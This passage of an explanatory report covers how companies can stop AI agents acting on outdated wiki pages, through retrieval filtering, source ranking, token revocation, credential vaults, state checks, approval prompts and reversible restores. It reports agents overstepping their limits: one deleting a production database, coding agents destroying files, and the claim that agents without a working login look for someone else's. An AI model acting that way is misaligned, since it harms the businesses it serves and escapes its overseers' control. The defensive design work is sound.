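The system can't rely on ranking to find the replacement page. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a vulnerability in lodash, a programming library, is still unpatched. The original warning closely matches the question. The note announcing the fix mentions a release and a version number, and similarity search ranks it 420th of 2,300 documents. Somebody therefore has to record that the newer document supersedes the older one.

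The best measured support for filtering comes from software manuals. Stuhlmann and colleagues asked 869 questions about software documentation with many versions. Restricting the search to the right document and version, together with an index organised by version, raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points across four models. GPT-5.4-mini answered 40.5% of the questions correctly with ordinary search and 85.5% with a plain filter on document and version labels. A more elaborate system that stored the versions as a graph reached 86.1%, so a company can get most of this benefit without building a graph. However, few wiki pages state a version number, as manuals usually do.

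*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) tested facts without version labels. Suppose a system has stored that a service runs on port 8000 and then receives a statement that the service runs on port 8080. Similarity can't show that the second statement contradicts the first. In Yadav's sample, contradictory statements averaged 0.81 similarity to the original, and restatements averaged 0.80. Yadav's product, MemStrata, instead checks whether two statements give different values for the same property of the same thing. If they do, it marks the older value as superseded and leaves it out of ordinary searches.

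When the model had to answer, it gave the old value for 15% to 40% of questions with ordinary search and 0% to 3% with MemStrata. Each of the four tests had only 20 to 30 scenarios, and the statements followed simple templates. Recognizing that two wiki pages written by different people describe the same property would be much harder.

MemStrata also treats the last statement it received as current. In a wiki, a chat message about trying another port could then replace the official value, and a late import of old pages could reverse correct updates. A safer rule would let a source supersede only sources of equal or lower authority.

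Filtering can remove the right page if its label is wrong. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a working system for official rules that faces this problem. The system automatically extracts labels such as validity from the documents and uses them to filter only when its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, it uses the labels only to rank documents higher or lower. A company could similarly filter by the labels page owners enter and use software-generated labels only for ranking.

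A search system needs a default for pages with no recorded validity period. *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) treats facts without a stated period as always valid. This is reasonable, since the opposite rule would hide most of a wiki, but it lets the old runbook through the filter if nobody has recorded when it stopped being valid. A small recency bonus still helps the system choose between pages from similar sources when neither has a recorded status.

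### Ranking by source

For the second step, the company can sort its sources into tiers. The retailer might put approved policies and official runbooks in the first tier, ordinary team pages in the second, and meeting notes and chat messages in the third. The search would first discard pages below a minimum relevance, because otherwise a barely related policy could outrank a team page that answers the question. It would then rank the remaining pages by tier, and by relevance within each tier. The security policy would rank above the meeting note, however recent the note is.

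There is less evidence for tiers than for filtering. *W-RAG* (2026) argues that a company's knowledge bases differ in authority and role, so a single ranking across all of them works poorly. It reports that taking the source into account substantially improved results, but the task was drafting company documents, where the main problem was incomplete coverage rather than outdated rules.

A fixed order also won't suit every question. If an engineer asks whether the orders database is down, a chat message from five minutes ago is a better source than any policy. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) handles this by telling a language model to consider a source's authority only for questions in fields such as medicine, law or finance. The retailer could similarly apply its tiers to questions about procedures and spending limits but not to questions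 about what is happening now.

In the third step, the model receives the information that the system used. Rajah measured the benefit on questions about long chat histories, using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. Each fact had a validity period if the text gave one. Including these periods in the model's input raised its score on questions about time from 49.6% to 88.1%, with the same stored facts. This agrees with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that large models can apply an explicit end date.

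### Removing a page or showing it with a warning

The main argument for removing outdated pages is that an agent can't follow an instruction it never receives. Warnings are less reliable. Devanathan and colleagues' support agents, for example, sent requests to a team named only in a note marked as no longer applicable. Warnings still help. When Yadav removed a textual marker of outdated facts from an earlier test, the accuracy of the ordinary search methods fell by up to 14 percentage points.

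Which pages the system returns can depend on what the reader will do with them. An agent that runs commands or approves payments should get only pages that are still valid. An employee researching how a procedure developed can see the old version, clearly labeled. If the filter removes every result, the system could still show the agent that a runbook exists, when it expired and which owner to ask, but leave out the commands.

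Some questions can only be answered from the old version of a page. Suppose the retailer lowered its purchasing limit from EUR 250 to EUR 200 on 1 July 2025, and an auditor asks whether an invoice from March 2025 was within the limit. If the system sets $t$ to March 2025, the same filter will return the old limit and exclude the new one. This works only if the company keeps superseded pages in the index with their validity periods.

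The system must also recognise when a question is about the past. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) turns its filter off when a question contains phrases such as "used to" or "before switching". Without this, the system couldn't have answered three of the 257 test questions. A list of phrases would miss the auditor's question, which contains only a date. Grofsky's system handles dated questions by excluding every document written after that date. This excludes the new limit, but the system would still return any limits that had lapsed by March 2025.

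Databases that investigators may need to consult should record both when something was true and when the system recorded it. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains this distinction and gives the memory software Graphiti as an example. If the invoice limit changed on 1 July but nobody updated the wiki until 20 July, an agent might have approved an invoice above the new limit on 10 July. The first date shows that the approval broke the rule, and the second shows that the agent could not have found the new rule in the wiki.

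Filtering by date isn't always right. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that the manual for Python 3.6.15 came out after the one for 3.8.10, because developers maintained both lines at once. An engineer responsible for an old server needs the manual for the version it runs, even if newer manuals exist. Questions about when something changed are harder, because the answer may not be in any single version. Stuhlmann and colleagues' full system compares consecutive versions in advance and stores the differences. On questions about changes that no document states, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 59% to 86%.

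Removing a page also discards valid instructions when only part of the page is out of date, as in the construction project where the new concrete grade applied to only some walls. The system should keep such a page and attach a warning that identifies the outdated part, at least until somebody splits the page in two.

### When sources of equal standing disagree

Filtering and tiers won't settle every conflict. Suppose a purchasing page gives the limit for price deviations as EUR 250 and a finance page gives it as EUR 200. Each department owns its page, both pages are in the first tier, and neither has an end date. With a recency bonus, the search system would pick one page without telling anybody that the other exists. It should show both limits, with the owner and review date of each page, and ask a person which one applies.

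*EnterpriseRAG* tests for this kind of answer. In one example, a memo schedules an event for 28 October and a website notice moves it to 29 October. A model that answers "28 October" scores 0 for recognising the conflict, while one that gives both dates and their sources scores 1. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) likewise argues that explaining why an answer is uncertain may be more useful than giving a single fluent answer.

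Some re-rankers could make conflicts between sources harder to notice. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* prompts the model to prefer sets of passages that agree and to avoid contradictory ones unless there is a good reason to include them. This makes the answer more consistent, but if three old pages repeat one limit and a single new page gives another, the re-ranker might drop the new page. The system should therefore look for contradictions before it removes passages for disagreeing with the rest.

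An agent needs to ask about a contradiction only when the difference affects what it does, since asking about every one would soon annoy the people it depends on. An invoice with a deviation of EUR 120 is acceptable under both limits, so the agent can approve it and report the conflict afterwards. A deviation of EUR 230 is acceptable under only one, so the agent should hold the invoice until somebody confirms which limit applies. That person should also have the page with the wrong limit corrected or marked as superseded, so that the agent doesn't have to ask again about the next invoice.

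## What limits the damage when a bad page still gets through?

Even if the retailer maintains its wiki well and filters its search results, its agent may still open the old runbook. The harm then depends on whether the administrator token still works and what safeguards protect today's orders from the restore command.

### Revoke the secret before cleaning the page

When an employee finds the token in the runbook, it is better to revoke it in the system that issued it before deleting it from the page, because deleting it removes only one copy. Confluence keeps earlier versions of each page, and GitGuardian points out that a secret missing from the current version "stays readable" in those. According to Atlassian's *Redact sensitive data from Confluence*, an administrator who blacks out a secret has to choose separately whether to delete the historical versions that contain it.

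The search index, exported files and the agent's own records may hold more copies of a token from a wiki page. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages among the places where a secret can end up once a model has received it. Revoking the token makes all these copies useless at once.

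Revoking can also break things. Perhaps somebody copied the token into a script that prepares the daily sales report. The retailer could work in this order:

1. Note which token it is, and check the database's access log for programs that still use it.
2. Give each of those programs its own new credential, with only the permissions it needs.
3. Revoke the old token.
4. Remove it from the page, the page history, attachments and exports. Then search the index, the tickets and the agent's notes for its first few characters.

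If nobody can work out within a day what uses the token, the retailer should usually revoke it anyway. Revoking it might break a report, but an engineer can repair that, whereas the retailer can't find out who has copied the token in three years. GitGuardian's *Historical Scanning now available for Confluence Data Center* (2025) advises treating any leaked secret as compromised, however long ago it leaked. The last step still matters after the token is revoked, because an agent that finds the token doesn't work may look for one that does.

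### What scanners find and miss

Companies use scanners to find the tokens they have lost track of. HashiCorp's *How to stop secret exposure in your collaboration platforms* describes one that covers Confluence, Jira and Slack. Among other things, it looks for strings that seem random. A common measure of randomness is Shannon entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the string's characters that are character $i$. A 32-character token with no repeated characters has an entropy of 5 bits. The word "password" has 2.75 bits, but no eight-character string can exceed 3 bits, even a completely random one. The measure therefore works well for long tokens and badly for the short passwords that people make up.

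HashiCorp's scanner then ranks what it has found. For four kinds of credential, including GitHub access tokens and Amazon cloud keys, it contacts the service to check whether the credential still works. But GitGuardian (2026) reports that vendors provide no way to check about 46% of critical secrets. A token for the retailer's own restore tool could well be one of these, so a scanner might find it but not be able to check whether it works. The retailer should assume that it does, since revoking a token that no longer works does no harm.

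Scanners also skip parts of the wiki. Atlassian's alerts check a page when somebody publishes or updates it (*What sensitive data is detected?*), so they would miss a runbook that nobody has edited since the company turned them on. Atlassian has a separate scan for existing pages (*What is a content scan?*). Its detection leaves out whiteboards and databases, and Palo Alto Networks' scanner leaves out personal spaces (*Begin Scanning a Confluence App*).

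GitGuardian scans only the current version of each page in Confluence Data Center, the edition companies run on their own servers. In the cloud edition, it can optionally scan earlier versions too. In April 2026 it began scanning attachments, because people also share secrets in screenshots and exported logs. A company can test its scanner by putting a revoked token in an old page version, a personal space, a screenshot and a whiteboard, and checking which ones the scanner reports.

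### Credentials that are useless to whoever finds them

A scanner will miss some tokens, so it helps if they expire quickly. If the restore tool had issued 15-minute tokens, the one the engineer pasted into the runbook would have stopped working that same day. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes creating a credential only when an action is executed and limiting it to the approved action, its target and a short period. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker, a program between agents and their tools. The broker issues short-lived tokens, each for one sub-task and tied to one agent's identity, so another agent that found a token couldn't use it.

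A vault, a protected store for credentials, can also log in on the agent's behalf. Kenney and colleagues tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic AI. The agent's code receives only a list of connectors, each standing for one outside service. To get data from GitHub, the code names the GitHub connector and sends a request without a credential. A trusted program outside the agent's environment adds the credential, but only if the request is going to the address registered for that connector. The credential never enters the model's input, so the model can't quote it in a ticket or save it in its notes.

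The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026. In one, a GitHub request succeeded although the code had sent no credential. They then looked for the credential in the places the agent's code could read, including 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations, and found nothing. They also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. OpenAI's service rejected a request because it had no login, even while the GitHub connector was active, so the vault had not attached the GitHub credential to that request. All 16 security checks gave the result the researchers had specified in advance.

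The other experiment used a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The request failed because the vault put the key in the request's header, while FRED expects it in the web address. No secret leaked, but such a failure still matters to a company because agents without a working login tend to look for someone else's.

The test was small, with sixteen checks on two connectors, and it ran fixed code rather than a model trying to get around an obstacle. The researchers did not test redirects or verify that the vault's audit log was complete. Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. They judged that the vault cuts the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. A vault that holds an administrator's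 token will still carry out an agent's request to overwrite a database. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a similar design for healthcare, also limits where the agent can send requests, how often it can send them and how large they can be.

None of these safeguards help while the old token still works. *Sovereign Execution Broker* warns that an agent still holding a standing credential can bypass the broker entirely.

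### Checking the page against the live system

An agent, or the software that runs its commands, can check whether a command's assumptions still hold before running it. This helps with outdated commands, which an administrator can't revoke like a token.

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, built such a check for coding agents. Their program reads each proposed action, works out what has to be true for it to succeed, and tests this without changing anything. If $\phi(a)$ is the set of assumptions behind action $a$, and $\psi(p,s)$ tests assumption $p$ in the current state $s$, the program looks for false assumptions:

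$$H(a,s)=\{p\in\phi(a)\mid\psi(p,s)=\text{false}\}$$

A program can check the conditions a command depends on before the agent runs it. If an agent wants to run the tests in a folder that no longer exists, the program can block the command and explain that the folder is missing.

On 2,508 actions, 94% of the program's warnings were right. Its combined accuracy score implies that it caught about 72% of the faulty actions. A check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 17.7 seconds for the best language model doing the same job. When agents received a warning, they corrected 95 of 100 faulty actions. Most of the faulty actions came from the agents' own wrong guesses in Python projects rather than from instructions on old pages, but the program can detect a missing folder in either case.

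For the restore command, the obvious assumptions are that orders-db-1 exists and that last night's backup exists. If the company has shut the server down, the first assumption is false and the check stops the command. If the old name now points to the live database, both assumptions are true, $H$ is empty, and the command runs.

A dry run, which lists the changes a command would make without making them, can reveal that second case. Suppose the backup dates from midnight and it is now 3 a.m. A dry run might show that the restore would remove 540 orders. An agent can recognise this as a reason to stop without knowing about the migration. If the runbook names a version of the restore tool, the agent can also compare it with the installed version, because the meaning of an option may have changed.

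These checks belong in the restore tool because in the runbook they would go out of date with everything else. The old page might well tell the reader to confirm that orders-db-1 responds, and that check would pass because the live database would respond.

Sometimes a check has no clear result, for example because the database is down and the dry run can't count the orders. Shan and colleagues' program lets such actions pass. This is sensible for a test command, which an agent can repeat, but not for a restore. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose that an agent pause when it lacks a required input, can't confirm the state of the system, or has no approval for a high-impact step. The agent then asks for the missing input, makes one limited check, or hands the decision to a person. In 144 scenarios, enforcing these pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous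 actions. Usability on authorised scenarios was between 75% and 92%, so the pauses also interfered with some legitimate work.

### Asking a person

The contents of an approval request strongly affect how much a person catches. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's rules.

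| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The action, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the overall effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts, which also roughly doubled the time they needed. "Restore backup to orders-db-1?" is a request of the first kind. A better request would state that the command replaces the live database, that 540 orders would disappear, and that nobody has reviewed the runbook since October 2024.

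People also stop reading permission requests when they get too many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for a classifier it had just made the default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

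Being careful in general doesn't seem to prevent hasty approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An agent should therefore ask for approval rarely, and mainly before steps that nobody can undo.

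Even an attentive approver may rely on the same outdated page as the agent. If an automatic check stops a share $c_1$ of harmful commands and the approver independently stops a share $c_2$ of the rest, the share that gets through is

$$(1-c_1)(1-c_2)$$

With $c_1=0.9$ and $c_2=0.75$, 2.5% gets through. But if the approver checks the command against the same runbook page, the two will match and the approver will accept it. Then $c_2$ falls to zero and 10% gets through. To catch the error, the approver needs facts from the live system, such as the output of a dry run, or knowledge of the migration.

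Waiting for an approver prolongs an outage. In the example, the shop received 540 orders in three hours, or three a minute, so a ten-minute wait would hold up about 30 orders. That delay is reasonable when it protects 540 orders, but not when it is repeated for every harmless command.

### Making mistakes reversible

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, the damage was at least partly permanent in 40% of cases. The researchers built a file system that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without the system and interrupted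 the user less. The system protects files on one computer, but not a database at a cloud provider.

Cloud providers can instead delay permanent deletion. Before an agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but volumes deleted through its API, which programs use to send requests, were erased at once. Railway employees knew of the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help after deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

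Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. Railway now delays deleting backups too, according to Abdelwahab, who recommends that agents connect through a service that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent connected this way could still use a permitted tool on the wrong database, so Abdelwahab's claim that it can't "go rogue" goes too far.

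Token permissions have changed less. Railway's *Public API* still limits tokens by where they can be used, and only the separate login for third-party apps lets a user approve particular permissions. When dimau asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, another forum member replied that Railway has none.

A 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed. Customers therefore need their own backups stored elsewhere. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that if a volume or project is deleted, the only copies that survive are those the customer has exported.

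Delayed deletion wouldn't save the retailer's orders either, because the old restore command overwrites data without deleting a volume. Railway can also rebuild a database as it was at any moment in roughly the last four weeks, and it puts the result in a new database while the original keeps running. If the retailer's restore tool worked this way, the outdated command would produce a separate copy, and an engineer could compare the two before switching over. Railway's guide also recommends practising a restore regularly in a scratch database. An engineer who followed the runbook during such a drill would discover that it was out of date before it was needed in an outage.

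### The old runbook with these layers in place

| Hazard | What stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent logs in with the token or quotes it in a ticket | Revoking the token | The wiki contains another token that the scanner missed |
| The agent has no login of its own for the restore tool | A vault that logs in for it | The connector fails, or has too many permissions |
| orders-db-1 no longer exists | A check that the server exists | The agent picks the wrong server instead |
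| orders-db-1 now points to the live database | A dry run, then approval | The approver trusts the runbook |
| Somebody approves the restore anyway | Restoring into a new database | An engineer switches the shop to the old data |

The retailer doesn't need to do all of this at once. Revoking the token takes minutes, and restoring into a new database protects the orders even if the agent, the check and the approver are all wrong.

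Damage from the outdated purchasing limit is harder to contain, because the payment would look ordinary in a dry run. If the agent can't read the current limit from the invoicing system, the retailer could wait a day before paying invoices the agent has approved, so that someone in finance can check a sample against the current limit.
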